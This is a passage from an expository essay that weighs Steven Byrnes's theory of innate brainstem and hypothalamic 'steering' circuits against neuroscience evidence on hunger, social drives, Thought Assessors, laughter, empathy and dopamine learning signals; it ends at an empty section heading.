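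For the rest of the cortex, the most informative experiment would be to briefly silence one area in a very young animal while it did something useful that it had no chance to learn. If the behaviour survived every such test, the brainstem would be the likely source. If it disappeared, Byrnes would have a second exception, and one in the visual or frontal cortex would be far more serious for his hypothesis than the first. Researchers would need to repeat the test as the animal grew, since an inborn ability might not appear until its connections matured. They would also need to control what the animal experienced in the meantime, as Wood and colleagues did with their chicks.

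## Do the hypothalamus and brainstem supply our basic goals?

Byrnes's hypothesis of innate steering combines three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem drive behaviour. The second is that these circuits also send the cortex and striatum their learning signals. The third is that every human motive, including friendship and the love of justice, ultimately comes from these circuits. Someone could accept that a hypothalamic circuit makes people hungry but doubt that anything similar makes them want a fair trial for a stranger.

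Experiments on mice support the modest claim very well and the claim about learning fairly well. The claim about all human motives rests mostly on inference, but the argument that a badly chosen reward function would leave an AGI indifferent to people depends on it.

### Hunger and flight

AgRP neurons, named after a chemical they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. They become more active when an animal goes without food. Researchers often study such neurons by giving them a light-sensitive protein, then switching them on or off through an optical fibre. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes an experiment on four mice that had drunk their fill of liquid food. Over 11 sessions, the mice licked for food much more after the light switched on their AgRP neurons. Adult mice that lose these neurons starve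 to death within a few days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*.

The review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* points out that, unlike adults, mice whose AgRP neurons are destroyed soon after birth go on to eat almost normally. A young brain can evidently develop another way to produce eating. This is compatible with Byrnes's view if other circuits in the hypothalamus take over, but if the cortex learns to do so, eating depends less on innate circuits than the experiments on adults suggest.

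The escape circuit for looming shapes is a simpler case. In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister put untrained mice in a box with a screen above it and a shelter inside. When a dark disc expanded on the screen, the mice ran for the shelter or froze. In 2018, Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues traced the decision to flee to a connection between the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, two parts of the brainstem. When they silenced neurons in the periaqueductal grey, mice that saw the disc froze instead of running.

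### Mating and fighting

David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found hypothalamic circuits for more complicated behaviour. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) switched on a group of neurons in male mice's preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The males began to sing in ultrasound, as they do when courting, even if they were alone. If there was a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse with them, they mounted it.

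Mounting depended on touch. Numbing the males' faces prevented it, but darkness and trimmed whiskers did not. The males also did not mount if the stimulating light went off before they touched the object. The team then recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine regions, looking for cells that responded more to touch and stimulation together than to either alone. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons responded this way, compared with 5–15% elsewhere. So the hypothalamus seems to supply a readiness to mate, and a touch on the face sets off the act.

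Another part of the hypothalamus is important for aggression. Switching on neurons there makes male mice attack females, castrated males and inanimate objects, and silencing those neurons reduces attacks, according to the review *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*. However, *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* notes that stimulation often fails to produce the expected behaviour, and that the animals' social and hormonal status affects the outcome.

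These experiments are good evidence that hypothalamic circuits can drive social behaviour without much understanding of the situation, since a mouse that attacks an object has presumably not concluded that the object is a rival. They are weaker evidence that the circuits are innate, because the mice were adults with a good deal of experience. Better evidence for innateness is that researchers can consistently find the same genetically marked neurons in the same place in different mice.

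### From driving behaviour to teaching

*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* tests whether hunger neurons affect learning as well as eating. Well-fed mice spent 30-minute training sessions in a particular setting. For 20 minutes of each session, light kept their AgRP neurons active, and the mice ate more. The light then went off while they were still there. When the mice later returned without any stimulation, the setting itself made them eat more. It had no such effect on mice whose neurons didn't respond to light.

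In other mice, a drug activated the AgRP neurons, but their activity did not drop suddenly during the session. These mice also ate more during training, but the setting had no effect on them afterwards, so eating there was not enough to produce the effect. The earlier mice seem to have learned from the fall in their hunger signal, which normally happens when an animal finds food.

The experiment doesn't show how the signal reaches the parts of the brain that learn. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found one likely route, which leads to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Activating AgRP neurons did not by itself raise dopamine there, but it greatly increased dopamine release when food appeared and reduced the response to cocaine. Inhibiting the same neurons in hungry mice sharply reduced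 the response to food.

AgRP neurons have no direct connections to the dopamine neurons, but they reduce inhibition of them by acting through another part of the hypothalamus. Activating the AgRP neurons cut the spontaneous inhibitory signals that dopamine neurons received from about 1.32 a second to 0.62. Even with the AgRP neurons active, mice had only a modest dopamine response when they first came across chocolate-flavoured pellets. The response was much larger once they knew the food, so an innate circuit was amplifying the response to something the mice had learned to recognise.

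Silencing the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced how much the mice ate over the next half hour. This shows that the signal affects motivation. Whether it also drives learning depends on what dopamine signals mean, which is a separate dispute.

### A circuit for loneliness

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found a social counterpart to hunger. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, kept adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with its companion, much as a longer fast leads to a bigger meal. In the preoptic area, the researchers found one group of neurons that was active during isolation and went quiet on reunion, and another that did the reverse.

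Switching on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even when they had not been alone. The mice avoided a chamber where light switched these neurons on, which suggests the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the isolation neurons made isolated mice less eager for company, and so did switching on the reunion neurons. Switching on the reunion neurons apparently satisfied the mice partly, since they preferred the chamber where this happened.

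The circuit seems to detect company mainly through touch. Some mice spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters. On reunion they sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. In another test, isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare tunnel.

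Unpleasant isolation and pleasant reunion are what a reward function would need to teach a mouse to stay with its group. But Liu and colleagues mostly measured what the mice did at the time, not what they learned. The reunion neurons connect to the midbrain area that contains many of the dopamine neurons, and dopamine rises in the striatum when mice meet again. The researchers presume that this connection helps to explain the dopamine rise, but they did not test it by switching on the reunion neurons and measuring dopamine. The case for a teaching signal is therefore stronger for hunger than for loneliness.

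### Do many cell types mean many instincts?

A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, which sorted neurons into types by which genes were active in them, provides a different kind of evidence. Although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons, a disproportionate share of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In Asterisk, Marblestone infers that much of the brain's evolutionary innovation occurred in these regions. That would make sense if a fairly generic learning system needs a complex system to train it, but he also calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

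Chen and Macosko (2026), two of the scientists behind the atlas, take the idea further in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They argue that the learning regions grow by adding copies of the same modules, so the number of cell types rises more slowly than the number of neurons, while the steering regions grow by adding new types, each suited to a particular job. The atlas data are independent of Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring this interpretation and for helping with the writing.

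Having many cell types probably implies a lot of innate machinery. If genes can distinguish one kind of neuron from another, they can give each kind its own connections. Stimulating particular cell groups in rodents can also produce thirst, itch or nausea. But much of this machinery may have little to do with goals. One of Chen and Macosko's own examples is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. The retina also has dozens of types of neuron, but no drives. A count of cell types therefore can't show how much of the machinery belongs to a reward function and how much controls things like breathing.

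It is even harder to infer that a region with few cell types has little innate content, because innate content can lie in the connections between ordinary neurons. Mice's inborn attraction to certain smells, which works through the cortical amygdala, suggests this.

### A tally or a learner?

If the hypothalamus and brainstem learn a great deal, they can hardly be a fixed source of goals. Byrnes accepts that they change with experience, but he thinks the changes are like a mouse's count of the fights it has won, not like learning from scratch.

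The evidence fits his description of that case well. Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues reported in 2020 that connections from the amygdala to the hypothalamus strengthen as a mouse gains experience of fighting. Some of their mice did not become aggressive, but according to Caltech, extra testosterone made these mice aggressive and strengthened the same connections. A hormone could plausibly turn up a dial, but it could not supply detailed knowledge that a mouse had failed to learn. Caltech adds that the training probably also changes other parts of the brain.

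*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* gives two more examples. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a lasting increase in their appetite for it. The superior colliculus has separate maps for sight, sound and eye movements, and it can realign them if an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take only eight adjustable numbers. For instance, matching two of the maps to the third would take four numbers per map, a scale and an offset in both the horizontal and vertical directions.

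Another finding from Anderson's laboratory is harder to describe as a tally. In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, Remedios and colleagues (2017) recorded from the aggression area of male mice. In inexperienced adults, encounters with males and females activated overlapping groups of neurons. The groups separated as the mice gained social and sexual experience, but not if the mice could only investigate others without mounting or attacking them. Ann Kennedy, one of the researchers, said scientists used to think of the region as "more like a plumbing system than a computer" (Neuroscience News, *Nature or Nurture?*).

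Many neurons changed their responses, which looks more like learning than an increase in one variable, although a single switch can also affect many neurons at once. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate the groups and led males to attack a day later, even though they had not practised attacking during those 30 minutes. Experience may have released an existing program, in which case Byrnes's description still roughly holds.

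Innate wiring alone cannot explain a response to something that played no part in the animal's evolution. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes mice that learned to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack another mouse. Neurons in the aggression area hardly responded to the poke at first, but after training they became active before, during and after it. Somewhere in the brain, the mice had learned an arbitrary association between the port and attacking.

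Other experiments suggest that these old regions take part in learned tasks. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues found that rats had trouble learning that a cue predicted food if the researchers silenced certain neurons in the lateral hypothalamus during the cue. In 2024, Barbara Peysakhovich and colleagues trained monkeys to sort visual patterns into invented categories. The task required no eye movements, which the superior colliculus is best known for controlling. Yet neurons in the colliculus represented the categories more strongly than neurons in a cortical area already known to contribute to such decisions. When the team inactivated the colliculus, the monkeys performed much worse.

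Byrnes could reply that the cortex, striatum or amygdala does the learning and that the hypothalamus and colliculus receive the results. His hypothesis requires learned ideas to reach those last two regions, since otherwise it couldn't explain how someone can feel ashamed of a spelling mistake. This reply fits all the recordings above, but it could make his hypothesis very hard to refute. A simple change in the hypothalamus would count as an adjustable variable, and a complicated one would count as the result of learning elsewhere.

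To help resolve this disagreement, researchers could prevent connections in a rat's lateral hypothalamus from changing, without otherwise altering its activity, and then teach the rat that 20 different sounds predict different foods. If the neurons there still came to distinguish the sounds, they would be receiving the results of learning elsewhere. If they did so only when their own connections could change, the hypothalamus would be storing a lot of arbitrary information, and Byrnes's division would be wrong for that region. Hunger could still be innate, but some of what counts as reward for an adult might then be learned in the circuits that were supposed to define reward.

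For now, Byrnes's distinction accounts well for the findings about mice that won fights and reasonably well for those about mice that gained sexual experience. It doesn't settle how to interpret the findings about the lateral hypothalamus and the colliculus.

### Can these circuits explain human morality?

The findings about hunger in mice probably apply to people fairly well. Fasting strengthens the human brain's response to food, and AgRP neurons do the same in mice. The details of the loneliness circuit may not apply even to all mice. Liu and colleagues found that isolation affected some strains much more than others, and that a strain with a moderate response showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. People can also take comfort from a phone call, which provides less sensory contact than a perforated divider does. If the human hypothalamus has a similar circuit, something other than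 touch must be able to satisfy it.

Parental care is perhaps the nearest thing in mice to compassion. *Stress drives a switch in sex preference* reports that activating one set of preoptic neurons makes male mice groom pups more and behave less aggressively, and that connections from the same area to the dopamine region drive maternal behaviour. This makes it quite likely that people also have innate drives that favour kindness to at least some others. But the mouse experiments can't show what else would lead a person to send money to strangers in a country they will never visit.

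A few human cases appear to come closer. Chen and Macosko list patients in whom stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity, the kinds of feelings that the boldest claim is meant to explain. But stimulating the hypothalamus can also affect fibres passing through it and regions connected to it, so the feelings needn't originate there. The same list includes déjà vu, a false sense of remembering. Because memory depends heavily on the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex, the stimulation may have activated learned material elsewhere in the brain.

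The cortex also influences these circuits. The isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues studied receive signals from the frontal cortex and the hippocampus. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes earlier evidence from operations on cats in the 1920s. When a surgeon disconnected the forebrain but left the hypothalamus attached to the structures below it, the cats hissed and struck out without provocation. When the surgeon cut behind the hypothalamus instead, they didn't. The rage therefore depended on the hypothalamus, and the forebrain must normally have suppressed it.

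This two-way influence makes it difficult to say where a motive ultimately comes from. Suppose a referee is furious with a player but gives him a fair decision. Perhaps the referee's cortex has overruled an innate drive. Byrnes would say that one innate drive has outweighed another, perhaps the wish for other people's respect, and that the cortex worked out what fairness requires. Recordings would show both regions active under either explanation.

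In her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues instead that the brain makes emotions such as anger and sadness by using concepts, many of them learned from a culture, to interpret bodily sensations. She argues that these emotions have no dedicated circuits. The same racing heart could become dread before an exam or excitement before a party. On this view, the mouse experiments found circuits for attacking and for seeking contact, and calling them circuits for anger and loneliness reads human concepts into them.

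*Two subsystems* concedes much of this. Byrnes doesn't expect innate circuits to match English emotion words one to one, and he distinguishes innate drives from the concepts people use to talk about them. Barrett also accepts that people are born able to feel pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or worked up. They disagree about how much more is innate. The circuits for mating, attack and isolation are too specific to be general feelings of pleasure and arousal, so the evidence from mice favours Byrnes on this point. It doesn't show that guilt or a sense of justice has a similarly specific source. If culture builds those from a few general feelings, a developer who wanted to reproduce them would find little to copy in the hypothalamus.

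Some people think that moral motives come from reasoning. Suppose Leila loves bacon but gives it up after a friend convinces her that pigs suffer as much as dogs do. Byrnes would say that the argument worked because Leila already disliked suffering, a dislike that goes back to an innate drive. Someone who disagreed could accept that she began with a drive to care about her own dog, but maintain that reason alone obliged her to treat pigs the same way. Byrnes supports his answer with arguments from philosophy and AI, but the experiments on mice cannot show which view is right.

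## How could innate circuits respond to ideas learned later?

If all human motives come from innate circuits, those circuits must somehow respond to ideas that evolution could not have anticipated. People lie awake worrying about a debt or a colleague's remark, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent either one. Similarly, programmers can't write code that refers to concepts an AGI hasn't learned yet.

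The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term *symbol grounding problem* for the broader question of how symbols inside a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark implying that she thinks he is stupid. The insult hurts only because of what he has learned about Rita, politics and how people hint at things. Learning alone can't explain the hurt, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates the right response, and something innate has to produce that signal. Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution, in which case his claim that the cortex learns from scratch would be false.

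### From a thought to a reaction

His proposed solution relies on Thought Assessors, the hypothesised circuits that learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's signals. The genes determine which signal an assessor predicts and where its output goes, and experience determines which thoughts set it off. The process has four steps:

1. The cortex forms a thought, such as a perception, a memory or a plan.
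2. Each Thought Assessor makes its prediction from that thought. One might predict goosebumps and another crying.
3. The Steering Subsystem either accepts the prediction and triggers the matching reaction, or overrides it on the basis of other information, such as the actual taste of food.
4. The result goes back to the assessor as the correct answer, and the assessor adjusts its connections accordingly.

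Nadia is four, and her grandmother keeps toffees in a red tin. Suppose Nadia's sweet-taste assessor uses a scale from 0 (not sweet) to 1 (very sweet), and that each experience closes a fifth of the gap between prediction and taste, a learning rate of 0.2:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.2 × (actual taste − old prediction)

At first the tin means nothing to Nadia, so the prediction is 0. She eats a toffee, her brainstem registers a sweetness of 1, and the prediction rises to 0.2. The second toffee raises it by 0.2 × 0.8 to 0.36, and the third by 0.2 × 0.64 to 0.488. Soon her mouth waters when her grandmother mentions the tin, because the words bring the same thought to mind. Nadia's genes only had to link a taste signal to an assessor, and the assessor to a circuit that makes her salivate, without containing anything about tins.

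When the Steering Subsystem accepts a prediction and the thought stays the same, the assessor learns nothing, because its own output comes back as the correct answer. It learns when the Steering Subsystem overrides its prediction. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024) illustrates this with a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about himself. When he was a schoolboy afraid of heights, a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually shut down a draining reaction because nothing was happening, and that this override retrained the assessors for fear. He calls the story "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it's right.

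One assessor predicts *valence*, an overall judgement of how good or bad a thought is. High-valence thoughts persist and can control behaviour, while low-valence ones are replaced by others. Byrnes uses valence to explain how reactions lead to motives. Once the idea of having a toffee has high valence, Nadia will fetch a chair to reach the tin.

Researchers have known since Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food that learned cues can trigger innate reactions. The claim that the brain has a separate assessor for each reaction is less certain, and the switch between accepting and overriding is Byrnes's conjecture. He has worked through the circuit in his head but has not simulated it.

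### Why people laugh at wedding speeches

*A Theory of Laughter* (revised 2024) applies the model to a social reaction. Byrnes thinks laughter evolved to signal play, so that a practice fight doesn't turn into a real one. He proposes an innate circuit that triggers laughter in company when there are some signs of danger but stronger signs of safety. Tickling fits this well, because it involves unexpected touches on vulnerable places, such as the front of the neck, by someone the person trusts. If the touches get too intense, the signs of danger outweigh the signs of safety and tickling stops being fun.

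The brainstem can detect a touch on the neck, but it can't understand a rude joke in a wedding speech. Thought Assessors could provide signals that let it respond to the joke. After years of embarrassing moments, the idea of breaking a taboo would lead some assessors to predict mild alarm, while the presence of friends would lead others to predict safety. The innate circuit would then respond as it does to tickling. This could also explain why so much laughter has little to do with jokes. The psychologist Robert Provine's assistants listened to people in public places and judged only 10–20% of the comments that came just before a laugh to be even remotely funny. One typical comment was "Can I join you?", which carries a slight risk of rejection.

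The evidence is best for the innate part. *Tackling Hominin Tickling* describes experiments in which young apes of every great ape species made panting sounds when people tickled them. Rats made ultrasonic chirps when tickled, but less so in unpleasant conditions, as Byrnes's rule predicts. According to Asterisk, researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes says he can't identify the neurons that weigh danger against safety, and he thinks nobody has studied them yet. Both claims could be true, since the neurons that produce laughter needn't be the ones that make this comparison.

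The step from tickling to jokes is conjecture, and there are rival explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* covers three older theories, which trace laughter to feelings of superiority, the release of tension, or incongruity. If incongruity is enough to cause laughter, the cortex could recognise a joke by itself and trigger the laugh without any weighing of danger against safety. Byrnes could reply that surprise is a mild sign of danger. He expects critics to call such replies unfalsifiable, and he concedes that the complaint is fair.

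### Sympathy and approval

It is harder to explain how an innate circuit could respond to someone else's feelings, because the brainstem receives pain signals only from its own body. Byrnes gives his most detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Hana is giving a talk when her boss notices a misspelt word on her slide, looks at her and winces. Circuits in her brainstem detect the eye contact and switch on a signal that roughly means she is thinking about another person. The signal directs her attention to him and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily sensations. Her cortex has learned that a wince means displeasure, and the idea of displeasure activates an assessor that originally learned to predict her own displeasure. Because the "another person" signal is on, her Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as his. He is on her side and his opinion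 matters a great deal to her, so his displeasure produces a strong negative reward just as she is thinking about the mistake. The next time she spots a misspelling in her slides, she feels bad before anyone else has seen it.

Byrnes calls the assessor's brief response to another person's feeling a "transient empathetic simulation". If Hana saw her boss as an enemy, the same circuit would make her enjoy his displeasure. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you. *Sympathy reward* makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. *Approval reward* comes from friends who are thinking about you, and it makes you want to impress them and avoid their blame. Byrnes thinks these two rewards are probably the main reason moral principles appeal to people. But sympathy reward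 can lead people to look away from suffering, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy, since either stops the unpleasant feeling.

Byrnes is much surer of some parts of this account than others. He calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, and describes the circuit for compassion and spite as more speculative. He guesses that the neurons for the "another person" signal are in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, and he doesn't know where the brain keeps track of friends and enemies. A version of the paper from May 2026 still has "a sketch" in its title. The animal evidence is also ambiguous. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly with it. Byrnes concedes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

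Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. In his view, a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will respond to "my friend is in pain" somewhat as it does to "I am in pain", because the two are similar, so some of the bad feeling will carry over. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Under Nadia's learning rule, this could happen quickly. If seeing a friend stub a toe at first produces a pain prediction of 0.5 and no pain follows, the prediction falls to 0.4 the next time, then 0.32. After ten stubbed toes it is about 0.05, but most people don't lose their sympathy like this.

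Byrnes's own circuit also depends on the feeling carrying over from oneself to others, so it faces the same problem. He proposes that the assessor involved learns only while a person is paying attention to their own body, so watching a friend stub a toe can't teach it that no pain will follow. If this is wrong, his explanation of lasting sympathy fails too.

Researchers could test the two accounts by finding neurons in rats that signal the presence of another rat and silencing them. If Byrnes is right, the rats should stop helping their companions but still learn to avoid pain themselves, whereas Millidge's account predicts that they will keep helping as long as they can recognise a companion's distress. The researchers would have to prevent the rats from hearing each other, in case squeaks are what rewards them.

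### A cue the rats had learned to dread

The most striking evidence for the model comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The rats in the experiment had never been short of salt. From time to time, a stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a strong craving for salt. When the stick next appeared, without the salt water, the rats rushed over, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not tasted salt since the injection, so they could not have learned from experience that they would now like it.

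Byrnes explains the result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The valence assessor, trained on the earlier disgust, still predicts something bad. Another assessor has learned to predict the taste of salt from the stick. An innate circuit combines that prediction with signals that the body needs salt, and overrides the bad valence with a good one.

An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict this. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes thinks the results differ mainly because of timing. The salt water arrived the moment the stick withdrew, but the sugar water came only after the rat had walked to a dispenser and opened a flap. He proposes that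 most assessors predict just a few seconds ahead and that only the valence assessor predicts much further. Balleine's results support him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. If Byrnes is right, a long-term aim such as paying off a debt depends mostly on valence, although he now thinks some of the other assessors predict further ahead in humans.

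The salt result has other possible explanations. Byrnes himself points out that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and so learned the rule from experience. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the brain recalculates a cue's value from the body's current state whenever the cue appears. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested something similar in the 1980s. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. These explanations also need an innate link between the body's needs and the value of salt, but they don't need a bank of Thought Assessors.

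The cortex might instead have planned the new behaviour, using its knowledge that the stick leads to salt and a model of what the body needs. But the rats had apparently never learned that salt relieves a shortage of salt, so the cortex would have to contain that fact from birth or get it from an innate circuit elsewhere. The second possibility would bring the explanation close to Byrnes's.

Recordings of dopamine neurons haven't settled this question. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the neurons' activity fell below its normal level when rats tasted salt, but rose sharply if the rats were short of sodium. This shows that the body's state can reverse the response to a taste, but not that it can do the same for a cue such as the stick.

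A better test would look in the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens for neurons that respond to the stick as a sign of salt. Byrnes expects these neurons to respond the same way before and after the injection, because he places the change further along the pathway, in the hypothalamus or brainstem. If researchers silenced the neurons, rats craving salt should ignore or avoid the stick but still drink salt water eagerly once they tasted it. If the rats approached the stick anyway, Byrnes's explanation would be wrong. Silencing the cortex would be less informative, because the assessors in his model get their input from the cortex.

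### Songbirds and fruit flies

In Asterisk, Marblestone cites two more examples. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Marblestone suggests the bird has built something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's. At the least, the example shows that a brain can produce a teaching signal by comparing its behaviour with something it has learned.

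It doesn't show that the brain can do this for any idea. Every generation of these birds needs to remember a song, so an innate circuit may have evolved to store the song, compare each note with it and send the error to the dopamine neurons. Some human concepts may also have innate starting points. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The detector picks out hands, and the infant then learns where people are looking, because eyes tend to turn towards hands. If such a concept always formed in roughly the same place in the brain, genes could specify a direct connection from that place to a reward circuit. This might work for hands, faces and perhaps distress, but is unlikely to work for a concept such as debt.

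The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. This looks a lot like a set of assessors, each trained by its own signal. But the compartments could all be learning whether something is good or bad, and differ only in how quickly they learn or how long their memories last.

There is less evidence in mammals. Byrnes predicts that the central part of the amygdala contains dozens of small groups of neurons, each sending signals to its own target in the Steering Subsystem and receiving its own teaching signal in return. He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues that found two groups of amygdala neurons that respond in different situations and connect to different cells. He had also cited the variety of dopamine neurons, but withdrew that evidence after the neuroscientist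 Nathaniel Daw convinced him that it had a different explanation. Marblestone considers the theory far from validated in its details and expects that testing it properly will take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Researchers could start by testing Byrnes's theory on a single group of amygdala neurons in mice, perhaps one that triggers freezing. The theory implies that activating the group should cause the same reaction in every mouse, but that the sights and sounds that activate it should depend on each mouse's experience. Blocking the group's teaching signal should prevent a mouse from learning to freeze at anything new, without affecting its existing fears or its ability to learn when to salivate. If the block impaired both kinds of learning equally, the two reactions would probably share a teaching signal, and the case for separate assessors would be much weaker.

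## What do dopamine signals tell the brain?

A Thought Assessor can learn only if something corrects it, and dopamine is the best-studied candidate for correcting the assessor that predicts valence. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts and dips in dopamine carry a reward prediction error. Others think these changes set the speed of learning, prompt the brain to look for a reward's cause, or do several jobs at once.

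### The classic account

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. An unexpected drop of juice set off a burst of activity. Once a monkey had learned that a flash of light meant juice, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, activity dipped below its normal level when the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in temporal-difference (TD) learning behaves the same way. Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*.

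At each step, a TD learner's error in predicting future reward is

error = reward now + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds the error times the learning rate to its current prediction.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits through a short delay and gets juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The light comes on at random times, so the prediction is always 0 just before it appears.

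| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the delay begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1, the juice is completely unexpected. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the prediction for the delay, which rises to 0.5. On trial 2, the prediction jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the light ends and the delay begins. This jump is an error, and it raises the prediction for the light to 0.25 before any juice has arrived. The juice then produces an error of only 0.5, which raises the prediction for the delay to 0.75. On trial 3, the light alone produces an error of 0.25. Eventually, the whole error occurs at the light. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip that Schultz saw.

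This way of learning needs only two neighbouring predictions at each step, not a record of the whole sequence. TD-Gammon, a program trained this way in the 1990s, played backgammon at a human level.

Real dopamine neurons match the table only roughly. In the table, the error at the juice shrinks before the error at the light has grown much, but in experiments the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades, as Byrnes noted in an early essay, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*.

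### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a different theory. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an article in The Transmitter, argues for the theory and illustrates it with the example of falling ill after a meal at a new restaurant. You first think back to what might have caused the illness, and only then predict that eating there again would be a bad idea.

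Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this into a mathematical model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to look for its cause. Some events, such as a taste of sugar, are important from birth. Others, such as a tone that comes before sugar, become important through learning. When a reward arrives, the animal checks whether the tone came before it more often than chance would explain. It then converts the answer into a forward prediction, using Bayes' rule:

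chance of reward given tone = chance of tone given reward × (number of rewards ÷ number of tones)

Suppose an animal hears 100 tones, and a drop of juice follows 50 of them. The chance of juice given a tone is 50/100 = 0.5. Every drop came after a tone, so the chance of a tone given juice is 50/50 = 1. If the animal also gets 50 drops with no tone before them, the chance of juice given a tone is still 0.5, but the chance of a tone given juice falls to 50/100 = 0.5. In both cases, Bayes' rule gives the correct chance of juice given a tone by multiplying the chance of a tone given juice by the ratio of drops to tones: 1 × 50/100 = 0.5, and 0.5 × 100/100 = 0.5.

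ANCCR's dopamine signal depends partly on the backward link, so the free juice should weaken the response to the tone. A TD learner that makes predictions only between the tone and the juice should show no change. But a TD learner can also make predictions while it waits for the next tone, and its error at the tone is then how much the tone raises its prediction. If waiting is worth 0 and the tone is worth 0.5, the error is 0.5. If free juice makes waiting worth 0.3, the error falls to 0.2. Both theories can therefore explain a weaker response, and telling them apart takes more elaborate experiments.

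### Evidence for the backward-looking theory

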